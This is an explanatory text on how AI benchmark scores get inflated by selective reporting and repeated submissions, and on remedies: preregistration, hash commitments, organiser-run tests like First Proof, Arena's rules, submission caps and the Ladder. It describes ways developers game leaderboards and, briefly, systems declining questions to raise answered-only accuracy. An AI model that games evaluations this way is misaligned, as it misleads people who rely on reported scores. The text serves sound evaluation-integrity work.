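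When true accuracy is near 100%, luck can't raise a score much, so the formula overstates the inflation. Suppose ten candidates have a true accuracy of 98% and each takes its own test of 50 items. The formula gives an inflation of 3.0 points, which would put the average top score at an impossible 101%. The actual inflation is 2.0 points, because each candidate has a 36% chance of a perfect score and at least one of the ten almost always gets 100%.

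A small test allows only a few possible scores, so a normal curve can fit them badly. Viakhirev and colleagues measured how far the winner's score exceeded the best candidate's true accuracy, and compared that excess with the one predicted by assuming normal errors. With eight items per candidate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the predicted excess was 13.1 points and the measured excess was 8.2. With 64 shared items, the prediction was 1.9 points and the measurement 1.8. On MMLU-Pro, the prediction was much closer even with eight items per candidate, at 19.0 points against a measured 18.9.

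Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are more common than under the normal curve, can make the inflation larger than the formula gives. Averages of several hundred pass-or-fail marks don't have heavy tails, but scores on a benchmark that measures the money agents earn might, because one windfall can dominate a total. Viakhirev and colleagues proved that if n candidates have independent errors of any shape with standard error s, the inflation can't exceed s × √((n − 1)/2). For ten candidates, this limit is 2.12 standard errors, compared with an inflation of 1.54 for normal errors. For a hundred, it is 7.0 compared with 2.5, so the limit is of little use for large pools.

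The formula also assumes that every candidate's score is equally noisy. Candidates that take shorter tests have noisier scores, so they are more likely to win by luck. Arbuzov considers ten equally good candidates whose standard errors rise in steps from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest wins 20.5% of the time and the most precise 0.85%.

The formula fails most when a developer creates new candidates in response to earlier scores, because it applies only to a pool that existed before anyone saw a result. Yang and Chen's guarantees exclude candidates built from benchmark feedback for the same reason. On a 500-item true-or-false version of the coin-flip task in *BAITBENCH*, the best of 501 sets of random guesses would score about 57%. A developer who instead changes one answer at a time and keeps each improvement will reach 100% by the 501st submission.

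## Fixing the sample before any result is known

The developer can reach 100% on a coin-flip test only because the questions stay the same while the answers change. An evaluator can prevent this by having the developer freeze the system before anyone picks the questions. A few other rules, agreed before the first run, block the remaining ways to choose a favorable sample.

### The protocol in order

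Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a medical question-answering system is right in a single attempt. As the evaluator, the hospital agrees on a plan with the developer before the system sees any test question.

1. Name the exact model version. One product name can cover several models in a year, so the plan should give a dated identifier. The developer then can't nominate whichever version turns out to have done best.
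2. Fix the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts. Otherwise the developer can nominate the best of twenty prompts, or resubmit by giving the system extra attempts at questions it got wrong.
3. Fix the selector. If the system writes several answers to each question, the plan states what picks the final one and what information it may use. This blocks filtering by anyone who has seen the marks.
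4. Freeze the system, then let the evaluator draw the questions at random. The developer can neither pick questions that suit the system nor tune the system to the questions.
5. Fix the exclusions and the stopping rule. The plan states how to mark refusals, time-outs and unreadable answers, which failures allow a rerun, and when the test ends. This blocks filtering under the name of data cleaning, and resubmitting under the name of collecting more data.
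6. Report every planned run, including the runs that crashed or went badly. This stops the developer from filtering out a whole test.

The stopping rule can considerably change a system's chance of passing. Suppose the hospital requires 80% accuracy and the system's true accuracy is 78%. On a fixed test of 500 questions, the system has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the developer may check the score after every 50 questions and stop as soon as it reaches 80%, the system has about a 44% chance of passing at the first check, and up to nine more chances if it fails.

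Step 4 gives the strongest protection. The frozen system is tested on fresh data, as Model 6 was in its retest, so its score isn't inflated by how many variants the developer tried and discarded beforehand. But this only holds for a single entry. If a developer freezes ten systems, enters them all and advertises the one that scores best, the inflation returns, so a standing test also needs to limit submissions.

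The evaluator's draw needs a rule too, since an evaluator who can redraw until the sample looks right is also choosing the questions. One solution is to number the questions in a large bank and pick the sample using the result of a public lottery drawn after the freeze date. The bank must also resemble the questions that users will ask. If most of the hospital's patients ask about medicines and most of the bank is about anatomy, even a random sample will mostly measure how well the system answers anatomy questions.

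In July 2026, NIST started a programme in which the evaluator holds the questions. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the programme will grade models on exclusive data. It will start with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

### Dating a plan, and counting the plans

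*Preregistration* means recording the evaluation plan, with a date, before any result is known. In the simplest version, the evaluator publishes the whole plan. This works less well when the plan contains prompts that a developer wants to keep private, or questions that would be useless once public.

A *hash commitment* fixes a document without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, it is impractical to construct a second file that matches a given string. The developer publishes the string on the day it finishes the plan and keeps the file private. After the test it releases the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published string. If the plan is short enough to guess, an outsider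 could hash guesses until one matched, so the developer should add a long series of random characters to the file before hashing it.

The same technique works for model weights and for the evaluator's own answer key. Outsiders can't hash a model that runs only on its owner's servers, so they have to rely on the owner's version label.

A published hash proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only plan. A developer with ten equally good models and a 500-question test could write ten plans, each naming a different model as the sole candidate, and publish each plan's hash in a different inconspicuous place. When the scores arrived, it could reveal the plan that named the winner and never mention the other nine. The published score would be too high by 3.2 points on average, the same as with no plan, but the revealed plan would make it look as though the developer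 had chosen the model in advance.

The remedy is a public registry that shows how many plans each organisation has filed. It should list every plan, sealed or open, under the organisation's verified name, allow no deletions, and unseal each sealed plan on a set date. Readers can then see, for example, that the winning plan was one of ten and ask about the rest. Statisticians can also use the count as the number of candidates in the inflation formula.

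A registry can't show whether someone secretly ran the test before filing the plan. Only step 4 prevents that, because nobody can run a test on questions that the evaluator hasn't drawn yet.

### What changed when medicine registered its trials

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries (Vaccaro 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

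Registration could plausibly cause such a drop. A trial that measures five unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 23% chance of finding at least one "benefit". Before registration, researchers could call that outcome the main one after seeing the data.

But the comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to registration. The registry opened in the year that divides the two groups, so anything else that changed around then could have contributed. Ordinary heart care improved over those decades, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and earlier trials may already have found the treatments with the largest effects.

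Psychology has similar evidence. When a large project repeated published studies, 36% of the repeats had significant results, compared with 97% of the originals, and the effects were about half as large. Vaccaro cites several later comparisons in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. These comparisons have a similar weakness, because researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may already be more careful or may be testing less likely ideas. The argument for fixing an AI evaluation's sample doesn't depend on these comparisons, because the inflation from hidden selection follows from arithmetic.

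### Plans for AI evaluations

*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) adapts preregistration to AI testing. Its protocol has six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the finished project. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator records the goals, design and analysis plan in a time-stamped repository. The evaluator then does pilot runs and collects the full data, checking that the data follow the sampling strategy in the plan. At the end of the sixth phase, the evaluator returns to the same record and explains every departure from it.

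Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol partly because commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems well. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its system scores highly, compare it only with weaker rivals, or choose the most flattering metric. The documents that large AI companies publish with new models give very little information about whether the company ran other benchmarks and left them out. A dated plan that lists the benchmarks would expose such omissions. A gap remains if the pilot uses the real test questions, because the evaluator can then adjust the protocol after seeing a result. Pilots should therefore use separate questions.

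NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, one of the draft's central recommendations is that evaluators begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. NAAIMES is a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Under its guidance, outside evaluators should precisely define the ability they are testing before they develop or run anything. They may improve prompts over successive runs to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a log lists the candidate pool, and it is more convincing if outsiders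 can check its dates.

Vaccaro is concerned about studies that use AI agents as participants, for example by giving them economic games or moral dilemmas. In a study of people, each extra version of an experiment requires recruiting and paying more volunteers. With AI agents, an extra version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one.

Vaccaro showed how much such freedom can change a result by testing whether language models exhibit *anchoring*, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question, handling of outliers and other reasonable choices, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three of these results and truthfully report that three models from different families all showed humanlike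 anchoring, which would sound like a check on robustness.

In Vaccaro's registration template, researchers enter the full text of the prompts, the exact model identifier, the retry limits, and the rule for handling refusals. For a model with downloadable weights, they also enter a hash of the weights. The most useful field for detecting selection is the history of pilot tests, where researchers state how many prompts and models they tried before the registered ones. Trying fifteen prompts is a normal way to design an experiment, but a researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. Readers couldn't tell this from a plan that records only that prompt.

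### Registering against a model that doesn't exist yet

Registration works best when the data don't exist yet. A drug company can't know how patients will respond before it treats them, but a researcher can run a released language model at any time, find a prompt that gives the desired answer, and then register that prompt as if it were untested.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to guard against *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it, together with a rule for which future models qualify. The test that counts then runs on the first qualifying model that any company releases after the registration, so the researcher can't have tried other analyses on that model before choosing the procedure.

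Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, though all predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of daily food logs and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day was the correct answer in about half the pairs. The researchers used 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per request. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time.

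They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven manipulations that had worked on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, six failed on Grok 4.20. The seventh, a high-temperature setting on the food task, still worked. With that setting, GPT 5.4 chose the second day 54% of the time and Grok 4.20 chose it 58% of the time. Across 20 models from four companies, 17 of 23 successful manipulations of the review task (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the food task (72.7%).

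Many of the food-task manipulations were probably luck. With 100 pairs the standard error is five points, so a result can cross the 53% line without any real bias. About 24% of all valid results on that task crossed it, and configurations that had crossed it on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, so past success barely helped to predict future success. It was a better predictor on the review task, where manipulations recurred 26% of the time although only about 12% of all results crossed the line. In both tasks, roughly a quarter of the false findings would have survived the protocol.

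A determined researcher could register the configuration with the largest false effect, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. At least 60% of these choices still failed on the next model. When the eligible models all came from one company, at least half failed, though the numbers were small. When Thomas and colleagues planted real effects in the food data, the protocol did not detectably increase missed discoveries. But a researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model.

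The rule for which models qualify must be exact enough for an outsider to apply. If it is vague, the researcher can declare an unhelpful model ineligible and wait for the next one, which amounts to nominating the model again. The method suits only research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, where a sound conclusion should hold on any competent model. A hospital evaluating one particular product can't test its successor instead, so it has to rely on new questions.

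### First Proof

First Proof, a series of tests on unpublished research mathematics, began with almost no control over the sample and added it later. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions that had come up in their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). They had already proved the answers and put encrypted copies online, to be opened a week later. The encryption kept the answers from the AI systems and, much like a hash commitment, let outsiders later check the answers against the copies posted beforehand.

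Anyone could take part, with any system. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but enforced no rules and did not officially grade the entries. An entrant could run a system fifty times, ask a mathematician to pick the most convincing proof, and post nothing on the questions where every attempt failed. Such a posting could show that an AI system had produced a particular proof, but not how often it would do so. The organisers said that this first set was not a benchmark.

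For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that match most of the protocol above. Each team handed over a finished program that used only publicly available models. The organisers started it on a fresh cloud machine that they controlled and gave it all ten problems in one file. They collected whatever it had written when it finished or reached the 24-hour limit. Each system got one run without human help, and each team had agreed in advance that the organisers could publish its outputs, code and logs.

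Four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40, because one system failed on one problem for technical reasons. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, and at least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

Before testing, the mathematicians who supplied the problems also registered a statement about each one's difficulty and the main idea of its proof. Richard Schwartz, who had adapted his problem from his published theorem on paper Möbius bands, wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Because Schwartz had written his statement first, nobody could later reinterpret the result as more original or more trivial.

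Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one of the four systems. This is a best-of-four score, similar to pass@k, except that four different systems make the attempts and the referees decide which are correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this isn't a 70% score for any one system. If four systems each had an independent 40% chance of solving each problem, together they would solve 87% of the problems on average.

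Sources disagree about the best single score. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives six or seven. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives six for the winning system, ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich. First Proof's later comparison with ProofCouncil implies seven.

The organisers didn't control who entered. According to the Chinese report, Google's mathematics system Aletheia was ineligible because the public couldn't use it, and OpenAI was the only large technology company to take part. A company that expects to do badly can stay away. The problems were also not a random sample of research mathematics. The people who wrote them had first tried them on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that the organisers used. Scores on such problems probably understate how well AI systems would do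 on unscreened research questions.

The third batch followed in October 2026, again with one run per system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. Of the other three systems, MerLean solved four, Siege three and Humanize none.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
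| Month (2026) | February | June | October |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Runs per system | No limit | One | One |
| Systems graded officially | None | 4 | 5 |
| Length limit for the human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Best single system | No official score | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | No official score | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

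The third batch introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, to encourage systems to decline problems when they had no good answer. Siege, an Anthropic system, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Anthropic could have quoted 60% on the problems Siege answered. The official score is three out of ten, because the organisers had fixed the list of problems and counted all ten.

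First Proof did not fix the amount of computation in either organiser-run batch. The 24-hour limit was the same for everyone, but in October ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra as one of its models, therefore solved its two extra problems at about fifty times the cost.

Comparing the batches is harder. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, but the problems, the length limit, the marking scheme and the underlying models all changed between those dates. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate. A gain of two problems could also easily be luck, since the standard error on ten problems is about 14 points for a system with a true success rate of 70%. Comparisons within a batch are safer because every system faced the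 same problems under the same marking scheme.

### Exploration and changes of plan

Vaccaro's template addresses some researchers' objection that a fixed plan stops them from following up surprises. It lets them run any analysis they like, provided they label it exploratory and don't present it as a test of a prediction made in advance. An evaluator can also explore on some questions and confirm on the rest. If a 500-question test sets half its questions aside for confirmation, the standard error at 70% accuracy rises from 2.05 points to 2.9. Readers can see this loss of precision in the error bar, which would not show the 3.2 points of inflation from picking the best of ten on all 500 questions.

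Another objection is that no plan can anticipate everything that happens in an experiment, and First Proof's second batch supports it. The organisers repaired small formatting errors in some solutions, and one system's technical failure left a gap. During grading, referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors told them to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the correction themselves. The rule was sensible, but the editors knew which system had written each proof and also issued the final verdicts. A stricter plan would have set the boundary before the proofs arrived.

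Carro and colleagues accept such changes and ask evaluators to explain them. A useful explanation gives the date of the change, the reason for it, and whether anyone had seen a score by then. The evaluator should also report the result under both the old rule and the new one. For example, if a system solves six problems on a ten-problem test and crashes on another before producing an answer, its score is 60% when the crash counts as a failure and 67% when the evaluator excludes that problem.

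Thomas and colleagues disclosed that they departed from their plan by including GPT 5.4. It came out shortly before they registered, and the registration didn't list it among the models already studied, but they included it for completeness. All seven manipulations in their main test came from GPT 5.4. Because they published the full results, a reader can repeat the comparison with the previous model, GPT 5.3. Five manipulations had worked on GPT 5.3, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

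## Running a leaderboard that accepts repeated submissions

First Proof could limit each system to one run because it used new problems in every batch. A standing leaderboard stays open for years, and the same developers submit to it repeatedly, which inflates the ranking in two ways. A developer can enter many variants in parallel and keep the luckiest, which produces the best-of-n inflation calculated earlier. It can also *adapt*, using each score to decide what to enter next.

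A developer can gain more from repeated submissions by using the earlier scores to build a new one. On the 500-question coin-flip test described earlier, the best of 100 sets of random answers will score about 56%. If the developer instead flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question, the result will score about 64%. Blum and Hardt describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine-learning contests.

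### How Arena rates models

Both problems came up in a long dispute over Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

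A model with a 100-point rating lead wins 64% of contests, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating after n votes is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

Arena began as a university project. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran it, reported that gifts were its only funding. Arena now sells evaluations of models as well as ranking them, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualized revenue of $100 million from this service. Arena's critics had an interest too, since several worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

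### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, 27 private models identified their developer as Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 private models and Amazon 7, while academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

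These counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate their origin, and 14 private models never stated theirs. The three months also ended just before Meta's launch, so the number of variants Meta tested may not be typical.

Singh and colleagues then entered pairs of Cohere's own models to see how much a second try could be worth.

| Models entered | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
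|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

The figures in brackets are the margins on the two sides of each confidence interval. If these are 95% intervals, each identical copy has a standard error of about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between them could easily arise by chance. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena (as Arena was then called), makes this objection using slightly different figures, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22). The objection is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer can still publish the 1069 and withdraw the 1052. Picking the higher score from two identical copies would gain the developer about 6 points on average.

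The 38-point gap between the two versions is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so Arena's voters probably consider one better than the other.

### How large the gain is

The two sides disagreed most about a simulation. The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain in the best score of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 variants in another, which can't both be right. The calculations in the paper's appendix support the second figure, so the 100-point gain isn't reliable enough to cite as a finding. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference, or in the text of the conference slides by Singh and colleagues.

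LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the variants' scores varied, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. In its own simulation, which used real Arena data to set up 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the best variant gained about 11 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind the reply, adds that the critics had not separated luck from real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

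The two sides give similar estimates of the gain from luck alone. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that is too high for 50 draws. The exact formula gives 14. The much larger gains appear only when the variants differ in quality, as in the appendix's example where their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

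| 50 variants, 3,000 votes each | Total gain (points) | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical variants, Arena's simulation | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Identical variants, exact formula | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Variants with a true spread of 20 points, exact formula | 47 | 43 | 4 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the whole gain in the last case as bias and warns that it would persist even with unlimited votes. The gain would persist because the chosen variant really is better at winning Arena votes, so Arena is right on this point. But the 20-point spread is an assumption, and outsiders don't know how much Meta's 27 variants differed. Arena could settle the question by publishing the private variants' scores without their developers' names.

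Arena's other defence is that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which played no part in its selection. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. An 11-point inflation after 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000. But companies advertise their rank at launch, when the inflation is largest. Arena could remove the inflation at once by dropping the pre-release votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a similar change in July 2026, when Arena rescored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month. The entry gives no reason for the change.

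### Adapting to the voters

Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but a model that has adapted to Arena's voters keeps its advantage. Private testing gives a developer data for adapting a model, because every variant receives real questions from users. In the Cohere experiments, testing one variant collected 5.9% of prompts, and testing three collected 19.4%. Some questions also recur, with 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts repeated word for word in January 2025.

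Singh and colleagues measured how much such data help by training three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from Arena, and the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data hadn't improved the model's general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. The experiment therefore can't show how many rating points the data would add on the live site.

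Arena's organisers also argued, according to The Decoder, that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is good. Whether it is good for a particular reader depends on what that reader wants to measure. A company building a general chatbot may want roughly what Arena's voters want, but a hospital choosing a model for clinical questions probably doesn't.

Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Arena rank of "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but the version that anyone could download was a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. TechCrunch reported a few days later that the downloadable version ranked 32nd. More votes for the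 experimental model could not have corrected the misleading rank, because they would still have measured a model that users couldn't get.

### Arena's rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues described private testing of several variants as an unstated policy, and LMArena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules let developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them, but didn't cover testing several variants at once. LMArena promised to add this to the rules, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 allows every developer to test multiple variants.

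LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But a rule that lets everyone enter many variants still favours developers that can afford to train many.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, describes the current process in more detail. A developer may test several variants privately, subject to Arena's capacity. Each variant gets its own code name and stays in testing until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena shares the results only with the developer. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end. If some of the votes were cast before the model's release, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until the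 model has enough new votes.

The policy doesn't specify how many votes are "enough". In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 rule is broader, covering every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them in part.

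| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban withdrawal and publish every tested variant's score | Applies to public models only; private variants can still disappear |
| Publish a strict limit on private variants per developer | No limit beyond Arena's capacity |
| Set clear criteria for retiring old models | A public list of retired models, but Arena keeps wide discretion |
| Choose which models meet in a way that reduces uncertainty, without favouring proprietary ones | Usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions; the ratings correct for unequal numbers of battles |
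| Disclose all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Retirements only |

One new rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a rank before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later text that also covers agents, keeps the rules on private testing almost unchanged. The changelog records no limit on private variants up to late October 2026. Arena promised in its mid-2025 policy to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in its 2026 policies it promises only a portion of the data. It still gives developers conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

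### Limits on submissions

A cap on submissions limits both parallel entries and adaptation. In the earlier example of equally good models on a 500-question test, entering 100 of them inflated the best score by 5.1 points. With a cap of four, the inflation falls to 2.1 points.

A submission cap works only if it applies to the whole organisation. In 2015, the ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. In June, the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit allowed about 47. They asked Baidu not to submit for a year, and the company apologised.

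Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. The test had 100,000 images, so each score had a standard error of only about 0.07 points. If the 200 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would have looked 0.08 points better. Picking the best-scoring entry could therefore explain part of Baidu's 0.24-point lead, but probably not all of it. This calculation leaves out any gain from adapting later entries to earlier scores, which the extra submissions also made easier.

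In its long-running face-recognition tests, NIST runs developers' software on photographs they never see, and it caps submissions by making each developer wait some months before submitting another algorithm. *The Leaderboard Illusion* likewise asks Arena to set its cap per developer rather than per model size, because outsiders can't check the size of a model that runs on its owner's servers.

### A hidden final test

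An organiser can also let people submit freely on one set of questions and decide the result on another. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, works this way. During a contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test data. Before the deadline, each team chooses a few final entries, often two, and Kaggle ranks the teams by their scores on a private part of the data, on which nobody has received feedback.

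The private score avoids most of the inflation that built up on the public leaderboard. Some remains because each team keeps the better of its final entries and the ranking still favours lucky teams.

A leaderboard that never closes has no natural time for a final test. Its organisers can run one every few months, but developers learn something about the hidden questions from each published result. The organisers therefore need a supply of new questions, and they need to run a few old models on every edition of the test so that readers can compare scores across editions.

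### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for organisers who must reuse one hidden test. It limits what an entrant can learn from each submission by announcing a new score only when the improvement is large.

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and sets the entrant's announced best score to zero.
2. The entrant submits a model, and the organiser scores it on the hidden test without revealing the result.
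3. If the score beats the announced best by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and announces it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old announced best.

Suppose the announced best score is 70%. A submission that scores 70.8% leaves the announcement at 70%, and the entrant can't tell whether the model did slightly better or much worse than before. If the next submission scores 71.6%, the organiser announces 72%.

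On the 500-question coin-flip test, changing one answer moves the score by 0.2 points. With a one-point step, an entrant who changes one answer at a time would no longer see which changes helped. An attacker could still change many answers at once until the reported score happened to rise, but would learn much less from each attempt.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee relies on the announced score changing rarely. With a one-point step, the score can rise at most 100 times, however many models the entrant submits. The entrant's next submission can depend only on the announcements so far, so the contest can unfold in only a limited number of ways. If the test is large enough, the scores are unlikely to be badly wrong in any of them.

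For n questions and k submissions, Blum and Hardt proved that a suitable step size keeps the announced best, with high probability, within about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the highest true accuracy among the models submitted so far. This leaves out a constant factor, and it holds even if the entrant uses every announcement to choose the next submission. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions the expression equals 0.117, or about 12 percentage points. With a million submissions it rises only to 13. If the organiser announces every exact score, an attacker's possible error grows roughly with √(k/n), so it can rise about thirtyfold over the same range until it reaches its ceiling.

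A 12-point guarantee is far too loose to rank close competitors. It covers the worst possible entrant, and ordinary entrants cause much less error. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to the submissions from a real Kaggle contest, it gave a ranking close to Kaggle's own. They also offer a version with no preset step size, which requires each improvement to exceed an estimate of the noise. In either version, an honest developer who improves a model slightly may see no change in score. But on a 500-question test with a standard error of two points, a half-point gain can't be reliably distinguished from noise anyway.

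### Why Kaggle contests showed little overfitting

Repeated feedback can distort scores, but Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting on Kaggle's public leaderboards. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), they compared scores on the public and private parts of the test data in more than a hundred contests. If teams had adapted heavily to the public data, their private scores would have been clearly lower, but in most contests the two were close.

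Large tests explain part of this. With 5,000 public questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.57 points. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good submissions would gain about 1.8 points if their errors were independent, and about 0.8 points at a correlation of 0.8. High correlations are plausible because contestants often borrow each other's methods and start from the same popular models. A gain that small is hard to see when comparing whole contests, but it can change who comes first when the leaders are a few tenths of a point apart.

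Contestants also rarely behave like the attacker in Blum and Hardt's paper. They submit models they expect to work on new data, and most test each change on their own data before using one of their limited daily submissions.

Kaggle's rules discourage teams from fitting their models to the public leaderboard, since only the private score counts. A team that does so wastes its effort and may drop many places on the last day. The findings therefore support allowing repeated submissions under a daily cap and with a hidden final test. They offer much less support for a leaderboard where a developer can withdraw its weaker variants and advertise the best score as the final result.

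## Scoring systems that choose which questions to answer

A submission cap limits how many entries a developer can choose from, but the system can still choose which questions to answer. If it replies "I don't know" whenever it would probably be wrong, its accuracy on the questions it answers leaves out its likely errors. Declining to answer is called *abstention*, and the share of questions a system answers is called its *coverage*.

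### What the declined questions could hide

Suppose a system has coverage c and accuracy a on the questions it answered. Its correct answers make up a share ca of the whole test. If it would have got every declined question wrong, its accuracy on all the questions is ca. If it would have got them all right, the declined share 1 − c is added, so

ca ≤ accuracy on all questions ≤ ca + (1 − c)

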